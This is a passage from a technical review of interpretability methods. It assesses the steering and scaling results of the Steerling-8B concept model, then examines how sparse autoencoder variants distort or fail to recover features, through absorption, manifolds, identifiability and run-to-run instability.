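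If the concepts matter to the computation, changing them should change the text. Since the logits are linear, changing an activation $k_i$ while holding the residual fixed shifts each logit by an amount we can calculate in advance. Madsen and colleagues instead tested steering that adds the direction of $K_i$ to the backbone's hidden states over several layers, before they reach the concept module. This is a standard steering technique, except that the direction comes from the model's own parameters rather than a later analysis.

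They steered towards 72 random concepts, and Mistral-Small rated each text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for its quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
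| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering the pretrained model brought out the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but it considerably reduced quality. About a third of the concepts did not become active at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute both problems to the absence of steering during pretraining.

They therefore added four short phases of steering practice to mid-training. One loss rewarded the model for activating the injected concept, and another for predicting words associated with it. In a controlled comparison over 10 billion tokens, these phases raised the combined score from 1.088 to 1.189 and hardly affected general ability. Even so, the final mid-trained model only roughly matched what prompting achieved with the pretrained model.

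The improvement is useful for controlling the model, but it is weaker evidence about how the model normally computes, because training directly rewarded the response. The same was true of the image classifier that Espinosa Zarlenga trained to respond to corrections.

Suppressing the concept "academic and commercial publishing" by subtracting its direction lowered the logits of publishing words but raised those of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". To avoid this, Steerling's suppression method lowers only the logits that the concept would raise. The side effect suggests that a concept's direction also carries associations that its name does not mention.

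### Is the cost a fixed offset?

Madsen and colleagues claim that interpretability adds only a small, fixed offset to how models scale. To test this, they trained four families of models: ordinary next-token predictors, diffusion models, and a version of each with the concept module. The backbones ranged from 10 million to 5 billion parameters. For each family and compute budget, they found the model size with the lowest loss, then fitted a curve of how this loss falls as compute $C$ grows.

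The paper describes the study as spanning three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets it lists span only a factor of about 17 for the ordinary models ($6 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ operations) and about 31 for the concept models ($10^{19}$ to $3.1 \times 10^{20}$). Steerling used $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, about 250 times the largest of these budgets.

The table shows the exponent $\alpha$ and the loss floor. The exponent comes from fitting the best loss as proportional to $C^{\alpha}$, so a more negative value means faster improvement. The loss floor comes from a separate fit and estimates the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

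| Family | Exponent | Loss floor (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

If the module multiplied the loss by a fixed factor, the exponents would be the same with and without it, and the curves would be parallel on logarithmic axes. Ismail and colleagues reported nearly parallel lines in 2025 and called interpretability a "fixed tax". In the newer fits, the exponents differ. For the next-token models, the difference is 0.010, so each tenfold increase in compute lowers the concept models' loss by about 2.3% relative to that of the ordinary models. For diffusion models, the figure is about 4.5%. Taken literally, these fits imply that the concept models would eventually overtake the ordinary models.

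Madsen and colleagues offer a more mundane explanation. The concept library is the same size in every model they trained, so the module makes up a larger share of the parameters in small models than in large ones.

| Backbone parameters | Concept module's share of all parameters |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 89% |
| 85 million | 55% |
| 400 million | 26% |
| 1.5 billion | 12% |
| 5 billion | 5% |
| 8 billion (Steerling) | 4% |

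Most of the parameters in the smallest concept models belong to a library the models can barely use, which raises their loss. This increase shrinks as the backbone grows, so the fitted curve falls more steeply. The slope therefore reflects both the normal benefit of scale and the shrinking relative size of the library. The study shows convincingly that the library's share of the parameters becomes small, but it cannot separate this effect from the performance penalty of making a model organise its latents around concepts.

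The lower loss floors have the same problem, since a curve that is steeper over the measured range tends to extrapolate to a lower floor. The uncertainty intervals also overlap in both pairs. For the diffusion models, the estimate depends heavily on the method of measuring loss, and four reasonable methods put the ordinary family's floor between 1.9 and 3.4.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the concept models have a lower loss floor. Since $\bar h = h$ in the finished concept model, an ordinary model with the same backbone could compute the same predictions, so its best achievable loss cannot be higher than the concept model's. The concept labels might still help training find a better solution, because they provide extra information about the text, but these fits are too uncertain to show that. Within the measured range, the fits show no sign of a penalty that grows with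 compute.

Steerling's loss was 2.72, higher than both predictions. The fit with a floor had predicted 2.61, which was fairly close, and a straight line on logarithmic axes had predicted 2.25. The comparison is only approximate because Steerling was trained on a different mixture of data from the smaller models.

### Do larger models become more interpretable?

All four interpretability metrics improved with compute in both concept families, which Madsen and colleagues take as evidence that models become easier to understand as they grow. But two of the metrics are training losses, and the reconstruction loss directly encourages a third, high concept contribution. Improvement in these three metrics mainly shows that larger models satisfy the constraint better. Alignment is more informative because no pretraining loss directly rewards it, and it improved mostly with the amount of training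 data. These trends don't show that scale makes ordinary models more interpretable, since those models have no named latents to score.

The results also depend on the measure. Ismail and colleagues found that concept detection accuracy, measured as AUC, stayed flat across three model sizes. The later study measured independence loss, which is higher when known and unknown concepts overlap more. A fit based on compute alone predicted a loss of 2.16 for Steerling, and the paper presents the actual value of 1.55 as better than expected. But a second fit, which treats model size and data separately and matched the smaller models better, predicted 0.62. Instruction tuning then raised the loss to 2.86.

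### Comparison with other models

Guide Labs also compared Steerling with open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The scores are average percentages over seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the instruction-tuned ones. Most of the other models' scores come from their developers' reports.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
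| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model scores about 6 points below the average of its peers, or roughly 10% in relative terms, according to the paper. After instruction tuning, the gap grows to about 12 points. Steerling is usable as a language model but clearly trails the stronger models in this group, which all date from 2024 or early 2025.

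The concept module is only one possible cause of the gap. Steerling was also trained with less compute, on data that contained little mathematics and code. Its masking schedule became too aggressive, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak before mid-training reversed the drop. Measuring how much the concept module hurts performance at this size would require an unconstrained model with the same backbone, data, schedule and compute, and the paper reports no such model.

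## Sparse autoencoders and the assumption behind each variant

Steerling-8B has no unconstrained counterpart, so we can't compare its computation with what it would have been without its concepts. A sparse autoencoder avoids this problem because its constraint is applied after training and leaves the model's computation unchanged. If the constraint distorts anything, it distorts the description of the model.

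### The objective

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give a general form that covers most sparse autoencoders:

$$z = \sigma(Wx + c), \qquad \hat x = Dz + b, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda\, S(z).$$

The encoder computes a raw score for each latent, $Wx + c$, and the activation function $\sigma$ sets most of these scores to zero. The penalty $S(z)$ grows as the code becomes less sparse.

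Each part of a sparse autoencoder corresponds to a claim about the model. It uses a weighted sum of atoms because of the linear representation hypothesis, and it has more atoms than the layer has dimensions because of superposition. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026), for example, uses 20,480 atoms for a 1,280-dimensional layer of GPT-2 large. The encoder is nonlinear because a linear readout separates overlapping features poorly, as in the earlier example of two features stored in one number.

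The penalty reflects the assumption that few features are present at once. With more atoms than dimensions, infinitely many codes can reconstruct the same $x$ equally well, so the sparsity constraint determines which one is used. The meaning of the latents therefore depends heavily on whether the assumption is right.

Sparse autoencoders build on sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field used in 1996 to explain patches of natural images. In 2023, Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable latents in language models, and in 2024 Templeton et al. scaled the method up to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Studies from this period reported latents that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, sycophantic phrases and Hebrew script.

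### Deciding which latents are active

Bricken and colleagues used a ReLU activation function and an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' strengths. The penalty therefore increases with the strength of the active latents as well as their number. Suppose an input contains a single feature of strength 4, the dictionary has the right atom with length 1, and $\lambda = 1$. The loss $(4 - z)^2 + z$ is lowest at $z = 3.5$, so the autoencoder underestimates the feature's strength by 0.5, or $\lambda/2$ in general. Training also usually has to hold the atoms at length 1, because halving a latent's strength and doubling the length of its atom would otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

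ReLU also causes a problem if a latent's raw score is slightly positive when its feature is absent. Lowering all the scores removes these false activations but makes real features look weaker than they are. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead use JumpReLU, which sets a score to zero if it is below the latent's own threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. They penalize the number of active latents (L0), regardless of how strong the activations are. A small change in a threshold has no effect on most inputs, so they estimate the threshold's gradient from inputs whose scores fall close to it. On activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B language model, JumpReLU reconstructed the activations at least as well as TopK at the same sparsity.

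TopK, which *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied to language models, keeps the $k$ highest scores for each input and needs no penalty. A comma therefore gets as many active latents as a technical term. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead keeps the $nk$ highest scores across a batch of $n$ inputs, so one input can use more latents than another. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch.

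| Variant | Which latents are active | What it assumes about features |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Those with a positive score | Few are present, and their total strength is low |
| JumpReLU | Those above their own threshold | Each has its own minimum strength, and the number present can vary |
| TopK | The $k$ highest for each input | Every input has the same number |
| BatchTopK | The $nk$ highest in a batch of $n$ | The average number is known, and one minimum strength suits all |
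| Matryoshka | Usually as in BatchTopK | General features come before specific ones |

The Matryoshka variant adds extra reconstruction losses meant to prevent a distortion discussed later. Newer variants add further assumptions. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) penalises the scores before the TopK step, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives each feature its own timescale across a text.

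### Which shapes a latent can pick out

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that the activation function also determines which concepts an autoencoder can find. They describe the function as a *projection*, which replaces the raw scores with the nearest code in an allowed set. For ReLU, the allowed codes are those without negative entries, so the scores $(3, -1, 2)$ become $(3, 0, 2)$. TopK with $k = 1$ also requires that at most one entry be nonzero, so it returns $(3, 0, 0)$. JumpReLU combines ReLU with a projection onto codes of zeros and ones.

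The allowed set shapes each latent's *receptive field*, the region of activation space where the latent is active. With ReLU or JumpReLU, a latent is active wherever a weighted sum of the activations exceeds some value, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose three concepts form clusters at positions 1, 2 and 3 along the same direction. A flat boundary can isolate the first or last cluster but not the middle one, because the side that contains the middle cluster also contains at least one of its neighbours.

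TopK keeps only the $k$ latents with the highest scores. If the encoder has no offsets, doubling $x$ doubles every score and the same latents are kept, so the selection depends only on the direction of $x$. TopK therefore suits concepts that lie at different angles. Its fixed $k$ also assumes that every concept needs the same number of dimensions, but days of the week, for example, need two and many other concepts need only one.

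Hindupur and colleagues tested both limits on synthetic data. To test the flat boundaries, they made two-dimensional clusters, some of which no straight line could separate from the rest. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 if a latent is active on every example of a concept and on nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 on a separable cluster but stayed below 0.5 on an inseparable one. TopK latents scored somewhat poorly on both.

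The other test used five clusters that spanned 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only if $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU activated more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters and mostly explained more than 80% of the variance.

They then designed an autoencoder called SpaDE to handle both cases. Each latent has a prototype $w_i$, a point in activation space, and the code is

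$$z = \mathrm{Sparsemax}(-\lambda\, d), \qquad d_i = \|x - w_i\|^2 .$$

Sparsemax projects onto codes whose entries are nonnegative and sum to 1. Such a code can have any number of nonzero entries. In the example of three clusters on a line, with prototypes at 1, 2 and 3 and $\lambda = 1$, an input at 2 has squared distances 1, 0 and 1. Its code is $(0, 1, 0)$, so the middle cluster now has a latent of its own. An input at 2.5 has the code $(0, 0.5, 0.5)$, which reconstructs the input exactly if the atoms equal the prototypes.

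SpaDE scored 1 on both the separable and the inseparable cluster. Its latents were also the most selective on DINOv2, a vision model, and on a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar. On DINOv2, it reached an F1 of 1 for classes such as French horns and gas pumps. These tests suited SpaDE, since Hindupur and colleagues had designed it for exactly the properties that the synthetic clusters had. They also focused on concepts that exclude one another, such as parts of speech or image classes, which they acknowledge as a limitation. In a language model, many features are usually present at once, and their strengths need not sum to 1.

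The results support the general argument more than they support SpaDE. Hindupur and colleagues compare this argument to the disentanglement theorem of Locatello and colleagues, under which a method needs biases that match the data. In a plain-language summary, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), they write that a latent will never activate for a concept outside its geometric bounds. In their own experiment, however, the ReLU latents activated for both the inseparable cluster and its neighbours. A person inspecting such a latent might conclude that the model mixes these concepts, when the mixing came from the shape of the receptive field.

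### How sparsity removes a general feature

A sparse autoencoder can distort features even if all of them are directions and its receptive fields suit them. Suppose a model represents dogs as $a + d$ and other animals as $a$ alone, where $a$ and $d$ are perpendicular unit vectors for "animal" and "dog". If 30% of animal tokens are dogs, a dictionary with atoms $a$ and $d$ has, on average, $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 = 1.3$ active atoms per animal token.

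If the dog atom is replaced with $a + d$ and the animal latent switches off for dogs, the dictionary still rebuilds every token exactly. Each token now needs only one active atom, so the average number of active atoms falls from 1.3 to 1.0. Sparsity therefore favours a dictionary whose "animal" latent means "animal, but not dog". The L1 penalty has the same effect. An atom of length 1 in the direction $a + d$ needs strength 1.41, so the average penalty is $0.7 + 0.3 \times 1.41 = 1.12$, still below 1.3.

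Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this *feature absorption* and prove that the loss falls continuously as absorption increases. If the dog atom is $d + \delta a$ and the animal latent drops to strength $1 - \delta$ on dogs, reconstruction stays perfect for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, while the sum of the strengths falls steadily as $\delta$ grows. Gradient descent can therefore move gradually from the faithful dictionary to the unfaithful one. In a simulation with four features, their autoencoder recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the more general feature stopped responding when both were present. Absorption was weaker but still occurred when the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time.

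Gemma 2 2B provides a clear case. One latent seemed to detect tokens that start with S, but it did not activate on the word "short", where a latent specific to that word activated instead. Switching off the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for S when it had to name the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent's atom, switching that latent off had almost no effect. The model therefore did represent and use the first letter of "short", and the exception was an artifact of the dictionary.

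Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on a language model, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure counts only cases in which a single other latent clearly takes over, so it probably underestimates the problem. A latent used to detect deceptive text, for example, will probably miss some cases for no visible reason.

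Sparsity also favors merging independent features. A dictionary can represent ten colors and ten shapes with 20 atoms, two of which are active for each colored shape. If it instead has 100 atoms, one for each combination such as "red triangle", only one is active at a time. A wider dictionary therefore has more room for merged features. Training a second autoencoder on the atoms can sometimes reveal this merging. Levinson describes an "Einstein" atom that broke down into "scientist", "German" and "famous person".

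Levinson trains the two autoencoders together and penalises atoms that the secondary one can easily reconstruct. On GPT-2 large, this lowered the average correlation between latents' activity by 7.5% and raised an automated interpretability score from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method also separated "too" meaning "excessively" from "too" meaning "also". Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. Levinson concedes that "Einstein" may be a valid atom. Neither penalty can show whether the model represents Einstein as one feature or three.

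### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, counter absorption by assuming that features form a hierarchy. They order the latents and add up reconstruction losses for several prefixes of the code:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \big\|x - (D_{1:m}\, z_{1:m} + b)\big\|^2 .$$

For Gemma 2 2B, the prefixes contained the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The early latents have to reconstruct the activations without the later ones.

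In the dog example, suppose the shortest prefix contains only the animal latent. If that latent is active on dogs, the prefix reconstructs $a + d$ as $a$, with a squared error of 1. If the latent is off, the prefix reconstructs nothing and the error is 2. Absorption raises the prefix's average error per animal token from 0.3 to 0.6, which outweighs the gain in sparsity unless the sparsity penalty is large.

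The results at an average of 40 active latents fit this reasoning. Bussmann and colleagues measured absorption with the first-letter test from Chanin and colleagues.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer. The slightly worse reconstruction is what we would expect if ordinary dictionaries gain some of their accuracy from absorption.

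However, nesting can introduce its own distortion. If one atom has to cover both dogs and other animals, its best direction is about $a + 0.37d$, which lowers the prefix's average error from 0.30 to 0.19. The prefix loss therefore pulls the general atom towards its most common special case. Such overlaps were small in the simulations by Bussmann and colleagues. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) also targets hierarchies, but its encoder uses matching pursuit, which picks atoms one at a time to explain what remains of the input.

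### The wrong number of active latents

In all these methods, the researcher chooses how sparse the code should be, either directly or through the penalty weight. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that a wrong setting can corrupt the atoms, though most papers treat the choice as a trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction in which no setting is wrong.

For example, suppose feature $A$ occurs alone on 20% of inputs, feature $B$ alone on 20%, and both together on 40%, always with strength 1 and in perpendicular directions. The dictionary has two atoms, but only one may be active at a time. With the correct atoms, the reconstruction of every input that contains both features loses one of them, so the average squared error is 0.4. If the atom for $A$ instead points halfway between $A$ and $B$, the dictionary reconstructs inputs with both features perfectly and inputs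 with only $A$ with an error of 0.5. The average error is then 0.1, a quarter of the error with the correct atoms.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove for a similar two-feature case that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum when the code is too sparse. They then simulated 50 correlated features, of which 11 were present on average. An autoencoder with an average of 11 active latents learned all the features correctly. With 5 active latents, every atom was a mixture of features, but the autoencoder's reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features at the same sparsity. The correct dictionary would therefore score worse in the standard comparison of sparsity and reconstruction. With 18 active latents, many atoms were still correct, so in this simulation an overly sparse code did more harm than an overly dense one.

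Each atom mixed in positive amounts of features that tend to occur with its main feature and negative amounts of features that tend not to. An atom for French poetry could thus contain a small negative amount of a Harry Potter feature. Steering with such an atom may push the model towards combinations of features that never occurred in its training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest this as one reason why steering with sparse autoencoders often disappoints.

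Nobody knows the true number of features per token in a real language model. One proposed indirect sign is the average similarity between pairs of atoms, which should rise if many atoms contain the same features. In the simulation, it was lowest at 11 active latents. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose steeply below about 200 active latents, which was also roughly where small sets of latents were best at classifying text. Many public autoencoders use fewer than 100. The agreement between the two signs makes it plausible that these autoencoders are too sparse, but the similarity curve is sometimes nearly flat over a wide range, so it is more useful for ruling out bad settings than for finding the best one. There may also be no single best setting, since at 750 active latents some of Gemma's latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed.

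This also affects how to read the Matryoshka comparison, which used the same layer of Gemma 2 2B with only 40 active latents. Part of BatchTopK's high absorption rate may come from a code that was too sparse for the layer. A less sparse code would probably still show some absorption, since Chanin and colleagues found it across a wide range of sparsity levels.

### Concepts on curves

All the distortions described since the dog example can occur even if every feature is a single direction. Some concepts, such as the days of the week, instead lie on curves or curved surfaces, called *manifolds*. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study how a dictionary whose atoms are single directions handles these concepts.

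They distinguish three outcomes. In *capture*, a small fixed group of atoms spans the space that contains the manifold, and their strengths give the position on it. In *shattering*, different atoms cover different stretches of the manifold, for example one atom per weekday. In *dilution*, many atoms cover overlapping stretches. Sparsity can favour shattering because with one atom per weekday, any day needs only one active latent, while a position in the plane of the circle generally needs at least two.

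They first built data from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space. TopK autoencoders with 512 atoms shattered the manifolds when $k$ was too low, captured them best near $k = 4$, and diluted them when $k$ was higher.

For a real model, they trained five types of autoencoder, including all the variants in the table above, on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Each concept's manifold came from sentences that differed only in that concept, such as the year or the temperature. None of the autoencoders captured the manifolds compactly. Rebuilding a manifold took many more atoms than it has dimensions, which puts these autoencoders in the dilution regime. When the concept was the year, most of them learned some latents that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that responded to the decade. For weekdays, latents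 specialised in single days.

Looking at these latents one by one might suggest that the model stores seven separate weekday features. To test whether the curved arrangement affects the model's answers, Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved activations from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. The probabilities of the answers shifted smoothly and predictably. Smoothness alone is weak evidence, because a network's outputs change continuously along almost any path. The predictable order of the answers is better evidence that later layers use the arrangement.

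Their account would also explain some known weaknesses of sparse autoencoders. Many different tilings cover the same curve equally well, so training runs can learn different atoms that capture the same geometry. Adding a single atom to steer the model may push its activations off the curve.

As a partial remedy, Bhalla and colleagues look for groups of atoms after training. Atoms that share a manifold tend either to be active together or to exclude one another, so the researchers fit an *Ising model*, a physics model of pairwise couplings, to the record of which latents are on. For colors, days and temperature, the couplings separated the groups clearly, as did a simpler count of how often latents are active together, but similarity between the atoms' directions did not. The method also found a manifold that nobody had been looking for, which represents the degree of measurement uncertainty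 in scientific text. However, the comparison of measures used only three atoms per concept, and latents that respond to several concepts make the groups harder to separate. Bhalla and colleagues call the approach a workaround until someone designs an autoencoder whose basic units are geometric objects instead of single directions.

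## Whether sparse autoencoders find features that are really there

Absorption, merged features and shattered curves are easy to recognise for anyone who knows the correct dictionary. Nobody knows it for a real language model, and the correct dictionary can even have a higher reconstruction error than a wrong one. We can prove mathematically that only one dictionary fits the data under certain conditions. Experiments on whether a language model's activations meet those conditions have had mixed results so far.

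### When only one dictionary fits

With more atoms than dimensions, some atoms have to overlap. Too much overlap makes the sparse code ambiguous even when the dictionary is fixed. Take four atoms of length 1 in a plane:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = (0, 1), \quad d_3 = (0.894, 0.447), \quad d_4 = (0.447, 0.894).$$

The point $(1, 1)$ equals both $d_1 + d_2$ and $0.745\,d_3 + 0.745\,d_4$. Both codes use two atoms and reconstruct the point exactly, so a limit of two active atoms does not rule out either one.

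In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson and colleagues use atoms arranged like this to prove an impossibility theorem. With such a dictionary, for any continuous encoder that respects the sparsity limit, there is another encoder that reconstructs equally well but activates different atoms on some inputs. Two training runs could therefore learn identical dictionaries but activate different atoms on the same input. The theorem proves that such dictionaries exist, but it doesn't show that trained autoencoders have them.

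A condition from the field of compressed sensing rules the problem out. A dictionary $D$ has the *restricted isometry property* if it roughly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse code:

$$(1-\delta)\,\|z\|^2 \;\le\; \|Dz\|^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\,\|z\|^2, \qquad \delta < 1.$$

Suppose two codes $z$ and $z'$, each with at most $k$ active atoms, rebuild the same activations exactly, so $D(z - z') = 0$. The difference $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries. If the condition holds for all codes that sparse, the left-hand inequality gives $\|z - z'\| = 0$, so the two codes are the same. If both codes rebuild the activations only to within a distance $r$, then $\|D(z-z')\| \le 2r$, and so $\|z - z'\| \le 2r/\sqrt{1-\delta}$. With $r = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.36$, the codes differ by at most 0.25.

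Nobody can check this condition for a real dictionary, because 4,096 atoms have more than $10^{96}$ combinations of 40. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for combinations that occur in the data, namely the atoms active on either of two randomly chosen inputs. They call this weaker condition the approximate restricted isometry property, and it is easy to measure in a trained autoencoder.

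When the dictionary also has to be learned, the data must be varied enough to determine it. If two features always occurred together, any two atoms spanning the same plane could replace the correct ones. Nelson and colleagues' second theorem therefore assumes that no two atoms always occur together and that the strengths of the active atoms vary freely enough. Under these assumptions, if two autoencoders satisfy the approximate isometry condition and have low reconstruction error, their dictionaries and codes are nearly the same, up to order and sign. The remaining differences vanish as the error goes to zero. When Nelson and colleagues formalised the proof in the proof-checking language Lean, they found that their original assumption about the strengths was too weak and strengthened it.

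This is statistical identifiability, so it guarantees that different runs agree, but not that they find the true features. Guaranteeing the true features requires an assumption about how the activations were generated. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, assume that every activation vector is a sparse sum of fixed feature vectors with nonnegative strengths, and allow more features than dimensions. Their training method controls sparsity by adjusting each latent's bias, a constant added to its raw score, so that the latent is active rarely, but not so rarely that it stops being useful.

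Chen and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers all the true features under certain further conditions on the data, and they believe this is the first such guarantee for an algorithm that trains sparse autoencoders. Their proof covers the training process, whereas the theorem of Nelson and colleagues applies only to autoencoders that have already reached a low error. On the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, a practical version of the method matched the best trade-off between sparsity and error, and its features were more consistent across runs than those of TopK. But the guarantee holds only if activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, and some features, such as weekdays arranged on a circle, do not obviously fit that condition.

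### Do repeated runs agree?

Nelson and colleagues tested their theory by changing a TopK autoencoder in three steps. They first allowed negative strengths, because ordinary dictionaries often use two atoms for opposite directions. Then they added a penalty for violating the isometry condition. Finally, they replaced the encoder with one that refines the code over five rounds, because a single weighted sum and a cut-off may be too crude to find the best sparse code.

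They trained each version with several random seeds and matched the atoms across runs. The table shows the overlap in active atoms, which is the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either. The synthetic data came from a known dictionary of 4,096 atoms, which pointed in random directions in one case and formed clusters in the other.

| Autoencoder | Synthetic, random atoms | Synthetic, clustered atoms | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
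|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.149 | 0.398 | 0.519 |
| With negative strengths | 0.487 | 0.393 | 0.631 | 0.524 |
| With isometry penalty as well | 0.487 | 0.497 | 0.526 | 0.585 |
| With five-round encoder as well | 0.997 | 0.873 | 0.375 | 0.356 |

With 40 active atoms per input, an overlap of 0.398 means two runs share about 23 of them. On synthetic data with random atoms, the full method made the runs agree almost perfectly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to plain TopK, which allows only positive strengths, because about half of the true ones were negative. But the last step, from 0.487 to 0.997, has nothing to do with signs. A slower, standard sparse coding algorithm reached 0.914 with the dictionaries from the second row, so the simple encoder was the bottleneck.

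On real activations, the full method agreed less between runs than plain TopK did, even though it had the lowest reconstruction error of the four on Pythia-160M (0.148, against 0.166 for TopK). The simplest change, allowing negative strengths, helped most on this model.

Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck before it reaches the best solution. They also acknowledge that synthetic data differ from real activations and that their dictionaries may be too small. Another possibility is that Pythia's activations are not sparse sums of fixed directions. In that case, the runs would have no single correct dictionary to converge on, however well training worked.

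Larger models show similar instability. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on Llama-3-8B from different random seeds and found that only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. Gerasimov and colleagues reported in 2026 that the subspaces spanned by the atoms recur across runs much more reliably than the individual atoms do, and that the stable features carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and prediction. The recurring subspaces are consistent with Bhalla and colleagues' suggestion that different runs can cover the same curve with different atoms.

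### More data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, examined how the amount of training text affects the features an autoencoder finds. They trained autoencoders on between 5 million and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same reference feature. The table gives the percentage of features shared for Gemma 2 2B.

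| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

More data clearly helped, but the usual benchmark scores hardly reflected this. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction and single-latent probing scores were often close to the reference, even though almost none of the BatchTopK features matched. Automated interpretability scores were sometimes higher with less data. Someone who looked only at the benchmarks could conclude that the autoencoder trained on less data had learned the same features as the reference.

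Checking only whether a latent's encoder and decoder directions have the same best match in the reference can also mislead. At 5 million tokens, 67% of BatchTopK latents met this looser criterion, but the match was often poor. In one such pair from the ReLU autoencoders, the small autoencoder's latent responded to medical topics, especially cancer, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code.

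Ghosh and colleagues also prove that autoencoders trained on different amounts of data converge to the same features as the data grow. The proof assumes that training finds the optimum and that all optimal solutions have the same features, but the second assumption is what is in doubt. Runs on equal amounts of data disagree too, so the figures can't realistically be expected to reach 100%.

### When the most important latents are the least stable

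Delisle and Tan found that in seven of ten language models, the latents that mattered most to the model recurred less reliably than others across runs, the opposite of what one would expect. They ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each latent to zero. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no match in a separate run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents.

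They traced this to *massive activations*, which are extremely large values that many language models produce in a few dimensions at a few tokens, such as the first token of a text. Because of these values, a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied. Call this direction $v$, with length 1. A TopK autoencoder can represent $10v$ with one atom equal to $v$ and a strength of 10. It can also use the two atoms

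$$\frac{v + u}{\sqrt 2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{v - u}{\sqrt 2},$$

each with a strength of 7.07, where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $v$. The parts along $u$ cancel, so the reconstruction is exact. TopK limits the number of active latents and not their strengths, so as long as there are latents to spare, nothing in the loss favours the first solution. The choice of $u$ is arbitrary, so each run can make a different one.

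The example also explains why these latents look important. If we set the first latent to zero, $5v - 5u$ remains. The model loses half of the large component and receives a component along $u$ that was never in its activations. Delisle and Tan tested this in four models by removing only the part of each top latent that is perpendicular to $v$. This alone caused 88% to 100% of the damage. Much of the apparent importance of these latents therefore came from disrupting a cancellation inside the autoencoder.

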